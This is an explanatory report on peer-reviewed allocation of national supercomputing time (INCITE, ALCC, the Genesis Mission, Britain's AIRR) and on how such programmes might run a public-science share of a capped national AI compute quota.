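# Peer-reviewed allocation of national supercomputing time, and whether it could run a science share of capped AI compute

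## How research computing time is awarded, and what a capped AI quota would be

A supercomputer consists of thousands of connected computers, or nodes, that can work on one problem together. Scientists apply for time on a national supercomputer much as they apply for a research grant. They write a proposal, experts judge it, and the winners receive an allocation, which is a stated amount of computing time for their project. INCITE and the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) run such competitions in the United States, and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking runs them in Europe. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) offers computing to researchers and teachers who work on or with AI.

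Several proposals would limit AI computing by law or treaty. If a country could use only a fixed amount each year, someone would have to decide how much to reserve for research of public benefit, and then which researchers should get it. Supercomputing programmes have chosen among researchers for some forty years, under conditions that partly resemble a cap.

### Why scientists compete for computer time

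INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), a programme of the US Department of Energy, awards time on two supercomputers: Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory. Users pay nothing unless they want to keep their results proprietary, in which case they pay the full cost.

Because applicants don't pay for computing time, they request more than is available. Berkeley Lab reported that scientists submitted 52 proposals to the first INCITE competition, requesting more than 130 million processor-hours. According to the Department of Energy's *The First Two Years of the INCITE Program*, the three winning projects shared 4.9 million hours, less than 4 percent of the total requested. Applicants have fared better in later rounds. In one round, described in HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact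 Projects*, scientists submitted 108 proposals requesting 103.5 million node-hours, and about seven in ten proposals received some time, though not necessarily all they requested.

An allocation provides only computer time. According to the Department of Energy's *ALCC FAQ*, a project must already have approved funding from another source before it can win hours. Researchers therefore have to convince both the funders who pay for staff and the people who control the machine.

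### From proposal to renewal

A university team that wants to simulate turbulent flames on Frontier in 2027, for example, could ask the computing centre for discretionary time before the call for proposals opened. The centre's director may award this small amount of time without a full competition, and the team could use it to adapt its software and measure how well the program runs. The call ran from 8 April to 15 June 2026. The team's proposal would set out the scientific question, the method, yearly milestones and the number of hours needed, and explain why no smaller machine would be enough.

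Each proposal then goes through two reviews. In merit review, experts in the field judge the quality of the science and its likely impact. In technical review, the centre's staff check that the team can use the machine well and has asked for a sensible amount of computing time. A committee of the centres' managers then makes the awards, relying mainly on the experts' ranking. INCITE expected to announce its awards in November. The university must sign a user agreement before anyone can log in. After that, the team must submit periodic reports. Teams with multi-year awards also go through a shorter review each year, in which reviewers check whether they met their milestones and whether their plans have changed.

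A team that has been awarded hours must still wait in a queue to use them. Chen, Poon and colleagues spent six months among users and staff of NERSC, an Energy Department computing centre in California. Their paper, *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2016), describes an allocation as a virtual currency that does not guarantee immediate access. A scientist submits a job, says how many processors it needs and for how long, and waits. Scheduling software fits jobs together to keep the machine busy, and large jobs usually wait longer. One scientist's biggest job, on about sixty thousand processors, waited almost a week. Users could move ahead of others by using twice the normal hours from their allocation.

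The same interviews show how people behave when hours are free but limited. One scientist had asked for 62 million hours, received 50 million, and concluded that 75 million would have been the right request. A cut of the same proportion would have left about 60 million. Applicants who expect cuts have a reason to inflate their requests, and technical review exists partly to catch this. NERSC staff also corrected mistakes after the awards by checking usage every quarter and moving hours from slow projects to busy ones. Another scientist, whose request for 15 million hours had been cut to 12 million, got the missing 3 million back this way. A national quota with a yearly limit would probably need something similar, since hours unused by the end of the year are lost.

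### Node-hours, GPU-hours and FLOP

Programmes count allocations in node-hours. One node-hour is one hour's use of one node, which holds several processors, and a job's cost is

nodes held × hours held × queue rate.

A job that holds 500 nodes for ten hours uses up 5,000 node-hours of its allocation at the ordinary rate, or 10,000 at a double rate for priority. INCITE's usual awards run from 500,000 to 2 million node-hours per machine, so the smallest would cover a hundred such jobs in the ordinary queue.

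AI developers more often count GPU-hours. A GPU, or graphics processor, is the type of chip that runs most AI work, and a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one GPU. Proposals to cap AI usually use the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The total FLOP used in training is the common measure of how much computing went into an AI model. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the hardware.

None of these units converts exactly into another, because the amount of work done in an hour varies by machine. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, treats 5 of Nvidia's H100 chips as roughly equal in speed to 16 of its older A100s, at 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for either set. An H100-hour is then at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, and an A100-hour a little under a third of that. At full speed, a budget of 10^21 FLOP would last about 280 hours on one H100 or 890 hours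 on one A100. Programs seldom reach a chip's top speed, and one that reaches 40 percent of it needs two and a half times as many hours for the same number of operations.

One remedy is to measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same capacity. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies total their different chips this way and publish the conversion rates they used. The fair rate between two chips depends on the job, because many scientific simulations need high-precision arithmetic, which chips designed for AI do much more slowly than low-precision arithmetic. An agency that divided a quota between climate modellers and AI researchers would have to choose a rate, and the choice would favour one of the two groups.

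### From the NSF centres to the NAIRR pilot

American academics had no such competition for computer time in the early 1980s. Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois who studied black holes, spent ten years begging for time from friends at US military laboratories and in Germany, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Network Gives U.S. a Chance to Catch Up* (1985). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, started a supercomputer programme in 1984. It first bought time on existing machines, more than 5,000 hours for over 200 projects. It then set up four centres in 1985, with a commitment of $200 million over five years, and a fifth in 1986. The centres formed consortia with universities, and peer-review boards began to allocate the time, according to the NSF's *Report of the Task Force* (1995). The task force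 wanted the agency's research directorates to take a larger part in allocation, so there was already a question of whether independent experts or the officials who fund the science should judge.

The Energy Department launched INCITE in 2003 and opened it to researchers it did not otherwise fund. The programme began with a tenth of one machine's yearly time. For 2027 it covers up to 60 percent of the node-hours on both Frontier and Aurora, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026). The department later added ALCC for work close to its own mission. When the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed the field in October 2024 for *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024), EuroHPC was a long-established programme with new AI priorities, and the NAIRR pilot was one of a newer group focused mainly on AI. The institute found that governments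 had not settled on one model.

### Which caps create a quota

A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on AI computing. Its consequences for science depend on what exactly it limits.

The most familiar kind of cap limits the size of a single training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid runs above one threshold and require approval and monitoring for those above a lower one. This kind of cap leaves no fixed total to share out, because one laboratory's permitted run takes nothing away from another's, and a country may carry out as many as it has chips for.

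A cap may instead limit how many chips someone holds. The draft treaty also does this, by banning anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. A limit on each holder still leaves no common pool. If the limit applied to a whole country, every chip in a company's data centre would be one a university could not have, and somebody would need to divide the stock. A limit on chips also indirectly limits use, because a chip can run for at most 8,760 hours a year. A country limited to, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents would have at most 876 million H100-hours a year to divide.

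A cap on total use creates a quota directly. Barnett describes a version in which each researcher or developer may use a certain number of operations in a period, say 10^21 FLOP a month, before the budget resets. The same rule could apply to a whole country, though Barnett does not propose this. The country would then have a national compute quota, a limit on how much AI computing it may use. Every model a company trained would leave less for everyone else in the country, as would every chatbot answer if the cap also counted the running of finished models.

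Few others seem to have worked it out either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposed agreements. Two of the eight include caps on chip production, but none of the paper's categories is a ceiling on a country's total computing use. This is only modest evidence, since the comparison covers enforcement and leaves out the commitments countries would make. Dean and Larsen describe a limit on the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable, which in their example falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. The company's total could keep growing, so no national pool would form. Auditors would still have to sort computing by purpose, as they would for a science share.

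No country has a national compute quota as of December 2026. Existing rules that mention amounts of computing use the size of a training run to decide which developers deserve extra scrutiny, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains. US export controls restrict the chips that China can buy, but they don't cap how much computing China may do with the chips it has. International schemes were still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage in April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

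They have not advanced much further politically. Hsiao's *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026) reports that in September President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and that the executive behind it conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be unachievable. The two governments did reach two agreements on AI, but neither sets an amount of computing for anyone. In September they agreed to open a channel on AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

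### A public-science share

If an AI computing quota existed, its public-science share would be the part that the government reserved for publicly useful research. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues list allocation among the main uses that policymakers could make of control over computing, and argue that computing suits the purpose because officials can measure it and keep people from using it. Nobody runs a public-science share of this kind, so any account of how one would work is an inference from programmes that do something slightly different.

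INCITE awards time on a machine that the government built, whereas a share of a quota would be permission to compute on chips that might belong to a university or a cloud company. The difference would be greater for teams that are turned down. A team that fails to get time on Frontier today can look for another machine or rent one. Under a strict national cap it might have no lawful alternative, so a panel's mistakes would do more harm. Supercomputers also run a great deal of work that has nothing to do with AI, so the government would need to say whether a climate simulation on AI chips counts against the quota.

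Existing programmes and proposals offer four answers to the question of who should get the time. The first is scientific merit. INCITE is the clearest case, as it makes awards mainly on potential impact. The second is government priority. ALCC also uses expert reviewers, but it asks them about relevance to the Energy Department's mission, and a proposal is unlikely to succeed without support from a sponsoring programme in the department. EuroHPC mixes the two by serving science and strategic industry from one pool.

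A government could also give modest amounts of computing time to many people quickly, as the NAIRR pilot does. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees thought this closer to what most researchers and start-ups need, which is a small cluster of GPUs on demand, without bidding for time on a large shared machine. Or a government could divide the quota by rule or price instead of by judgement. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable allowances for companies that run AI models, and describe distributing them free according to past use or an efficiency benchmark. They aim to cut energy use and help academics and small firms compete, but do not discuss a reserve for science. Allocation by past use would need such a reserve, because a laboratory that did little computing in the baseline years would start with almost nothing.

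## INCITE: awards by scientific merit and technical readiness

INCITE gives a few teams a very large amount of computing time each, and it relies on scientists to pick the teams. Both choices follow from the programme's view that the biggest machines are for research that nobody could do on a smaller one.

### The case for ranking by impact

Katherine Riley, director of science at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), said INCITE's strength is that its awards are "substantially larger than available elsewhere". They are often 100 times the size of awards from more widely available programmes, according to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*. *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) values an average award at several million dollars.

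The argument for concentrating time in this way is that some research is much less valuable at a smaller scale. One of this year's projects (INCITE, 2026) will train a medical AI model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on the health records of millions of American veterans. The team's existing models can process about 4,000 tokens, or pieces of text, at a time, but an average patient's history is more than 126,000 tokens long. INCITE awarded the team 800,000 node-hours across Frontier and Aurora. If it had divided its 2026 time equally among all applicants, each would have received roughly 480,000. With that amount, the team would probably have had to build a smaller model, or one that processes less of each history.

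INCITE then has to choose between projects that have little in common. This year's winners include an atom-by-atom simulation of HIV and a study of colliding neutron stars. An official could check whether either project serves a government priority, but it takes a specialist to judge whether the method will work and whether the answer would change anything in the field. INCITE also ignores who funds a project, so a good idea can win without belonging to one of the Energy Department's own research programmes. The process depends on experts being able to pick the best of many good proposals, which is harder than spotting the bad ones.

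### Who may apply, and for how much

INCITE allocates 60 percent of the time on Frontier and Aurora, ALCC 30 percent, and the centres' directors the remaining 10 percent. Researchers from any country can apply to INCITE, whether they work at a university, company, national laboratory or federal agency. Six of the 75 projects for 2026 have leaders at foreign institutions, including University College London and the University of Melbourne.

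Every project, foreign or American, now needs the department's approval. Berrill and colleagues listed this condition in April 2026, but Bykov (2025), in *OLCF User Meeting*, had listed the same criteria eight months earlier without it. It lets officials overrule the scientists, at least on paper. A government with a national quota might use such a veto against foreign applicants, since their work would use up hours that the country could not replace by buying more chips.

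The usual range for an award extends to 2 million node-hours per machine, up from 1 million a year earlier. INCITE asks teams that want more to make a special case, and a request below a fifth of the average award usually belongs in another programme. Actual awards vary more than these guidelines suggest. The largest 2026 award on a single machine, 3 million node-hours on Aurora, went to AuroraGPT, a project at Argonne to train AI models for science. That was about a tenth of all the Aurora time INCITE awarded. The same project had received 770,000 node-hours on Aurora the year before, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 81 high-impact projects*. At the low end, a chemistry team at the University of California, Los Angeles received 150,000 node-hours for research on catalysts.

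At least eight of INCITE's 75 projects for 2026 aim mainly to train large AI models. Its reviewers therefore already compare AI training with physics simulations, as the administrators of a public-science share might have to. The reviewers don't have to choose a conversion rate between machines' node-hours, because INCITE budgets each machine separately and does not let teams move hours between them.

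Companies go through the same competition as universities. A company that plans proprietary work must discuss it with the programme manager before the call closes, sign a special user agreement and pay the full-cost charge. Using proprietary software or input data does not by itself trigger the charge.

Projects of commercial interest can receive INCITE time. Company researchers lead four of the 2026 projects, including one at the fusion company Type One Energy that will use 1.1 million Frontier node-hours to predict how the company's own power plant design would perform. INCITE charges companies the full cost of their time if the results will stay private. An agency running a science share could also separate projects by whether their results stay private, but the charge would work less well. Today the government can in principle spend the money on more computing. Under a fixed quota it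 couldn't, so a private project would leave fewer hours for public research whatever the company paid. The agency would have good reason to send such projects to the commercial part of the quota.

### How INCITE judges a proposal

The main part of a new proposal is a narrative of up to 15 pages. INCITE suggests about four pages on why the research matters, six on its objectives and milestones, and five on the technical case. Each review panel covers one discipline, and a separate panel on data and AI may also assess a proposal where relevant. The 2026 round had 109 reviewers from around the world, many of whom serve for several years to give the panels some continuity.

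Reviewers consider the merit of the science, the method, the team and the size of the request. They also look closely at whether the project could run elsewhere. Since proposals from different fields compete for the same hours, Berrill and colleagues warn applicants not to assume that reviewers already know their work. INCITE encourages researchers in a field to agree on one plan for a major problem and apply together, but it discourages "umbrella" proposals, which bundle separate projects under one title. A joint application moves some of the ranking from the panel to the field, whose members know the competing ideas better but may also protect established groups.

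On the technical side, INCITE generally looks for projects that need at least a fifth of one of the machine's major resources, such as its processors, memory or network. A fifth of Frontier's 9,856 nodes is about 1,970. At that size, a team with the median 2026 Frontier award of 700,000 node-hours would use up its year's time in about 15 days.

Few programs run well on so many nodes, because the processors have to exchange results, and each may spend more time waiting for the others as their number grows. Applicants must therefore submit scaling tests, ideally of the program they will use, on the machine they are requesting. In a weak-scaling test, the team enlarges the problem in proportion to the number of nodes, and the running time should stay about the same. In a strong-scaling test, the team keeps the problem the same size, so doubling the nodes should nearly halve the running time.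 A Purdue University team that simulates air flow over hypersonic vehicles showed nearly perfect weak scaling on up to 512 nodes of Aurora, and received 315,000 node-hours on that machine. AI teams can instead show how many training samples their software processes per second as they add nodes.

Projects made up of many small, independent jobs find it harder to win an INCITE award, because an ordinary cluster might run them just as well. INCITE may accept such a project if the work would otherwise take far too long and the team has software to manage all the jobs. This could matter for a science share, since AI researchers often need many modest training runs, for example to compare training methods. A panel that followed INCITE's rules closely would reject some of these researchers for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas.

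The awards committee consists of the INCITE manager, the directors of the two computing centres, their directors of science and other senior managers. The committee gives potential impact more weight than readiness, but the call for proposals sets no numerical weights, which leaves the managers some discretion when an exciting project has weak test results. They can also award less time than a team requested. Each proposal includes a table of milestones and the node-hours each needs, so the committee can see which goals a smaller award would still cover.

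Awards run for one to three years. For the yearly review, INCITE advises teams to show how the time they have used relates to the results they promised. In the 2025 and 2026 rounds, 55 of the 56 teams that applied for renewal got it. A team needs the programme manager's permission to apply for renewal, so some weak projects may drop out before applying. Even so, a team that wins a three-year award can be fairly confident of keeping it, and the hours it keeps are not available to new applicants.

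### Results of the 2026 round

OLCF, the Oak Ridge computing centre, reported that INCITE received 143 proposals for 2026, requesting more than 141 million node-hours, and made 75 awards. Berrill and colleagues count 142 proposals, including renewals, and report that 53 percent succeeded. The rate for new proposals alone was 46 percent, which is the better guide for a team that doesn't yet have an award. The table compares this round with the previous two, using figures from HPCwire for 2024 and from Bykov for 2025.

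| Award year | Proposals | Awards | Overall success rate | New proposals | Renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 108 | 75 | 69% | not separated | not separated |
| 2025 | 146 | 81 | 55% | 45 of 110 (41%) | 36 of 36 |
| 2026 | 142 | 75 | 53% | 56 of 122 (46%) | 19 of 20 |

The overall rate fell slightly between 2025 and 2026, while the rate for new proposals rose. Fewer teams were up for renewal in 2026, which left more room for new ones. An agency that made many multiyear awards in the first year of a quota would have little compute left for newcomers in the second and third years.

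INCITE awarded about 69 million node-hours for 2026, a little under half of what applicants requested. This total combines hours on different machines, so it is only a rough measure. Demand was about 2.2 times the available time on Frontier and 1.8 times on Aurora. Reviewers rated about 125 proposals (88 percent) meritorious, but some 50 of those teams received no time from INCITE. Rejecting only the poor proposals would not have reduced demand much, so the awards depended mostly on how the panels and the committee ranked the good ones.

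Press reports have also put the number of awards at 77, a figure that may well come from an earlier version of the list. INCITE's file of project summaries contains 75 summaries (56 for new projects and 19 for renewals), which matches the count by Berrill and colleagues. But the file's bookmarks list 78 names, 77 of them numbered, and three of the 78 have no summary.

One of the three is William Collins of Berkeley Lab. The official notice still lists his project on weather extremes among its highlights, with 210,000 node-hours on Polaris, a smaller Argonne machine that INCITE no longer offers. But the Polaris awards in the 75 summaries already add up to 2.449 million node-hours, and Berrill and colleagues give the total as 2.45 million. The final figures evidently exclude Collins's project, so 75 is the better count. It is unclear what happened to the three projects.

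The public also learned of the awards late. They were due in November 2025, and INCITE's copy of the notice is dated 17 November, but OLCF posted it on 7 April 2026, and the file of summaries dates from May. The previous year's summaries were ready on schedule in November (INCITE, 2024). The notice does not explain the delay. The new requirement for departmental approval could explain both the delay and the missing projects, but this is a guess.

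Applicants for 2027 were due to hear in November 2026, and their awards begin on 1 February 2027. No public list of winners seems to have appeared by 5 December. The last announcement took a long time to reach the public, so the winners may already know. Delays like this would be more serious if an agency were dividing a legal quota, because outsiders could not check who had received the country's limited hours until well into the year.

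### Readiness tests and newcomers

The technical review may favour teams that already know these machines. A new team has to adapt its software to the processors in Frontier or Aurora, and test it on many nodes, before it wins any INCITE time. Bykov told applicants that the technical reviewers look favourably on teams that include the developers of their software or have clear links to them. Staff at Argonne and Oak Ridge lead 12 of the 75 projects for 2026, and managers from both laboratories' computing centres sit on the awards committee. This suggests that working near the machines helps, but it doesn't prove favouritism, since the two laboratories may have submitted many strong proposals.

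Newcomers can practise before applying to INCITE by asking the centres for discretionary time, which is available all year round. Bykov advises them to ask at least two months before the call closes. Discretionary awards run to thousands of node-hours. A one-hour test on a fifth of Frontier uses nearly 2,000, so an award covers only a few tests at that scale, although much of the preparation needs far fewer nodes. The centres also run workshops and hackathons, and they assign specialist staff to help each project that wins time.

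INCITE has also reserved 10 percent of its time for early-career researchers since 2022. Applicants qualify if they finished their doctorate within the past ten years and have never led an INCITE project. The panels judge them by the same standard as other applicants, and the committee then considers those they find meritorious separately.

In the 2026 round, 37 early-career researchers applied and 13 won, according to Berrill and colleagues (OLCF reported 14 winners). They received 16 percent of the time INCITE awarded, well above the 10 percent it had promised. Their success rate, about 35 percent, was still lower than other applicants'. If all 37 proposals were new, as the eligibility rule implies, 43 of the other 85 new proposals succeeded, or 51 percent.

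Reviewers rated 89 percent of the early-career proposals meritorious, almost the same proportion as for the whole round, so a lack of basic merit doesn't explain the gap. The early-career proposals may have ranked lower among the meritorious ones or had weaker technical tests. With only 37 applicants, the gap could also be due to chance. The reserve does get hours to people who have never led an INCITE project, but their success rate was still lower.

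Dropping the readiness test would be a poor solution, because a badly prepared team can waste hours that another team could have used well. A science share would have the same reason to keep the test. It would also have more reason than INCITE to set aside time for practice, because under a strict cap even tests on rented chips would need hours from somebody's quota.

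## Awards by government priority: ALCC, the Genesis Mission and Britain's AI Research Resource

INCITE's reviewers can judge which of two fusion simulations has the better design, but they have less authority to decide whether fusion deserves more computing time than neutron stars. That depends partly on how much the public values new energy sources compared with knowledge of the universe. The American and British governments settle part of this question by naming the purposes for which some public computing is available, then asking experts to choose among the proposals that fit.

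### The case for government priorities

When computing time is short, someone has to weigh one field against another. Panels of scientists do this even if they claim to judge only quality, because the result depends on who sits on each panel and how managers combine the panels' rankings. A government that sets priorities openly has to defend them to legislators, and voters can eventually replace it, but they cannot vote out a review panel.

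Governments also control things that a project needs besides computing. The US Energy Department pays for research staff and runs laboratories and experiments, so it can give computing time to teams that already have the people and data to use it. It can also give time to urgent work in national emergencies, which are among ALCC's stated purposes. A panel looking for scientific impact might give a low rank to an urgent but routine study.

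A compute cap would strengthen this argument, because every hour reserved for science would be one that companies could not use. A government would have to defend the size of the reserve to companies and voters, and could do so more easily by pointing to cancer drugs or cheaper electricity than by citing panels' high ratings of the projects. Officials may still back the wrong field, but they have a better claim than a panel to make the choice.

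### How ALCC chooses

The managers of the two computing centres award INCITE time, while the Energy Department runs ALCC itself, through its office for Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR). According to the department's *Call for Proposals*, an internal working group makes the awards. The group consists of ALCC's manager, programme managers from across the department and ASCR's leaders.

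Before the group decides, outside experts in the field assess the science, and specialists at the computing centres assess the plan for using the machines. According to the Department of Energy's *Proposal Submission Information*, the department's programme managers also review the proposals. Awards depend on the quality of the research, how well it responds to departmental and national priorities, and its computational merit. ALCC also favours risky projects with large potential benefits and aims to bring new users to the biggest machines.

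The Department of Energy says ALCC focuses mainly on the department's own research priorities and "administration priorities". Applicants must say which part of the department's work their project supports, with choices ranging from nuclear physics and biology to fossil energy and the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The call does not require the department's sponsorship, but a project has little chance without support from the relevant programme, so a proposal that the outside experts like could fail simply because an official did not comment on it.

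The department may reject a proposal without expert review if the research is unrelated to the department's mission, has no recognised source of funding, or needs more time than the limit for a machine.

ALCC asks for less proof of readiness than INCITE. It accepts scaling tests but does not require them, which should help AI researchers who need many modest training runs rather than one very large one. INCITE will sell time for proprietary work, but ALCC rejects any project that needs a full proprietary agreement. A company can still keep some of its ALCC work private if it releases a meaningful set of results and data. That rule would suit a capped quota better than charging for proprietary work, as INCITE does, because the public would get research in return for its computing time.

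For the year that began on 1 July 2026, the department accepted applications from 17 November 2025 to 26 January 2026 and promised decisions by 29 May. It has now dropped the short pre-proposal, which it could decline before applicants wrote a full one. The single application includes a narrative of up to 15 pages, a table of milestones and details of the planned runs. This change saves strong applicants time, but weak applicants now write full proposals that someone has to read.

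Awards used to last one year. Teams may now request up to three, provided they have research funding for the whole period, and they must apply for renewal each year to get the next year's hours. The department expected to offer 40.5 million node-hours in 2026–27, on these machines:

| Machine | Node-hours for ALCC, July 2026 to June 2027 |
|---|---|
| Frontier (Oak Ridge) | 20 million |
| Aurora (Argonne) | 16 million |
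| Perlmutter, nodes without GPUs (NERSC) | 2.25 million |
| Perlmutter, nodes with GPUs (NERSC) | 1.25 million |
| Polaris (Argonne) | 1 million |

Almost nine-tenths of these hours are on the two machines that INCITE also uses. ALCC takes back some unused hours twice a year and gives them to other projects.

### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

In July 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) awarded more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects. The department's call describes ALCC awards as small to medium, but the average was about 680,000 node-hours, roughly three-quarters of INCITE's average for 2026. Both averages mix machines of different speeds. The projects were based at 14 universities, 10 laboratories and 8 companies. These are counts of institutions, not projects, so they can't be used to work out how much time each group received.

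Twenty-five of the projects won time at Argonne, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Department of Energy announces 25 projects awarded access to Argonne supercomputers* lists their titles. Eight concern fusion or nuclear reactors, and four concern large AI models, including one led by the company Oumi to make them more reliable. Others simulate jet engines and battery materials. But at least three study basic physics with no obvious use in energy, namely the magnetism of a particle called the muon, the remnants of neutron-star mergers, and neutrinos.

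The 2026 awards should have started in July, but the department does not appear to have announced the winners. It published the 2025 results within about a week of the start of the computing year.

### How the Genesis Mission selects projects

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. A White House official said the government is committing more than $5 billion to expand it (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Genesis gives teams money first and deals with computing afterwards, whereas ALCC gives computing time to projects that already have money.

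The first call for applications, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), opened in March with about $294 million. Most of its topics came from a list of national challenges. The department's offices wrote narrower "focus areas" under each topic, and every application had to fit one of them. The topics included critical materials, nuclear fission, fusion, quantum science and "discovery science", so basic research was eligible, but only if the team would use AI to do it.

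Small teams could apply for Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to test whether AI gives them a real advantage. The Department of Energy decides after six months which teams are eligible for Phase II, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026). Phase II awards last three years, and the department estimated their size at $6 million to $15 million. It expects only a small fraction of Phase I teams to get one. Teams that had already shown an advantage could apply for Phase II directly.

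The agency could award a science share in the same two stages. It would give many teams a small allocation to test an idea, and save the large allocations for ideas that worked. The tests would provide evidence that INCITE's reviewers often lack when they compare proposals from different fields.

The department also restricted who could apply. A Phase I team needed partners from at least two of three groups: national laboratories, companies, and universities or other nonprofits. Each institution could lead only one application per focus area, so a university with several ideas about fusion had to choose which one to lead before the department's reviewers saw any of them.

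An AI-generated summary of the department's March webinar, posted by MIT (2026), lists the main criteria as innovation, the potential advantage from AI, relevance to the mission of the office concerned, and the strength of the team. According to the summary, reviewers could come from inside and outside government, but the department might use only its own. A separate review covers foreign influence and other security risks, and applicants cannot appeal against its result.

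Phase I applications closed on 1 May, and the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) named 278 projects on 22 July. Selection therefore took less than twelve weeks, compared with about five months for INCITE. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. The department said the call drew the largest response in its history, but the announcement does not give the number of applications needed to calculate a success rate. The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to a nuclear energy project and was four times the top of the range the department had estimated for Phase II.

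In October the department added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six more Phase I projects. This brought the first year's total to 297, by the department's own count in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

### Computing time for Genesis projects

The Genesis call did not allocate any computing time. According to the webinar summary, applicants had to describe what they would need and arrange their own computing where possible. The department expected requests for time on its machines to exceed supply, and would allocate any time later through a separate process. In April it added "availability of computational resources" to the policy factors it may consider when selecting projects, so it could turn down a good project for lack of computing time.

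The July announcement promised the winners access to the Genesis Mission Platform, which offers AI models, software for building AI agents, and supercomputers at the national laboratories and partner facilities. Winners still have to apply for access through a dedicated Department of Energy web page. Slides from the Department of Energy (2026) show allocations as part of the American Science Cloud, which links the department's supercomputers with its laboratories and commercial cloud companies. It is unclear who decides how many hours each project gets, or by what standard.

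Microsoft has also promised researchers $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years, according to Burt. Split equally among the 297 projects, that would be about $135,000 each, a small fraction of the value of an average INCITE award.

Awarding money and computing time separately would be riskier under a cap. A government might fund 300 teams and then find that its science share had enough hours for only 200, and the other 100 could not simply rent chips. Under ALCC, a team can win a grant and then fail to win time. An agency could avoid both problems by awarding money and hours in a single decision. The April change to the Genesis rules is a small step in that direction, because it makes officials think about computing before they choose.

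### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) provides computing specifically for AI. It consists mainly of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government chooses which fields are eligible, and independent experts judge the projects.

The first of two calls in 2025, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), ran for only a week, from 30 June to 7 July. University and public-sector researchers answered 17 questions online, and a panel of AI researchers was to judge the answers rapidly. Projects had to concern fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, or defence and national security. A form like this takes applicants little effort, but a one-week window favours people who hear about the call immediately and already have a project in mind.

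The next call, the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), gave applicants a month, until 21 December, and was also open to charities and British companies. It covered materials, fusion, medical research, engineering biology and quantum technologies, along with AI systems that could make discoveries on their own. Specialists in science and supercomputing joined the AI researchers on the panel. The call offered 200,000 and 1,000,000 GPU-hours, apparently as two sizes of award. A million GPU-hours would use all 5,444 of Isambard-AI's H100 chips for about a week and provide at most 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A few awards of that size could use up a noticeable part of a small country's quota.

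Both panels had to consider how well a project fitted the priority areas, how ambitious it was, and whether it would be impossible without the machine. They also looked for previous use of GPUs and signs that a lack of computing was holding the team back. In the June call, teams had to show that they lacked computing rather than expertise. This test is easier to prepare for than INCITE's scaling runs, but it is harder on newcomers, who cannot build a track record in a week.

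The priorities changed a good deal in five months under the same government. Materials research was on both lists, but defence was only on the first, and fusion and quantum technologies were only on the second. The difference may not reflect a change of mind, because the calls belonged to different parts of the government's AI policy and the government described the November call as the first in a series. A researcher whose field is missing from one list may find it on the next, but cannot count on this when planning several years of work.

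### Whether priorities crowd out other research

The main objection to government priorities is that they change with each administration and push out unfashionable work. The usual reply is that experts still judge every project on its merits.

The reply is right about quality but less convincing about the range of fields that get computing time. Reviewers can stop a weak fusion project from winning, but they may never see a strong project in a field that is not on the list. In ALCC, officials also make the final choice after the expert review, and can take the department's priorities into account again then.

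Some of the awards went to basic physics, which is somewhat reassuring. ALCC gave time to research on muons and neutron stars. The July list of Genesis awards from the Department of Energy (2026) includes both a study of quark-gluon plasma, the hot matter that filled the early universe, and a project on separating rare earth elements. An October award went to an MIT team that calculates how quarks interact. But particle and nuclear physics have their own offices in the department, so they already had advocates there. The quark-gluon plasma team also proposed to use machine learning, as the call required. Machine learning may be the best method for the problem, or the team may have chosen it to get the funding.

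Evidence on how changes of administration affect awards is also weak. In 2021, under President Biden, insideHPC's *ALCF Computing Time Awarded to 16 projects* (2021) described ALCC's aims as advancing the department's mission and bringing in new users. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility described them in almost the same way in 2025, under President Trump. For the 2026 round it also mentioned economic competitiveness, but a change of wording need not affect who wins.

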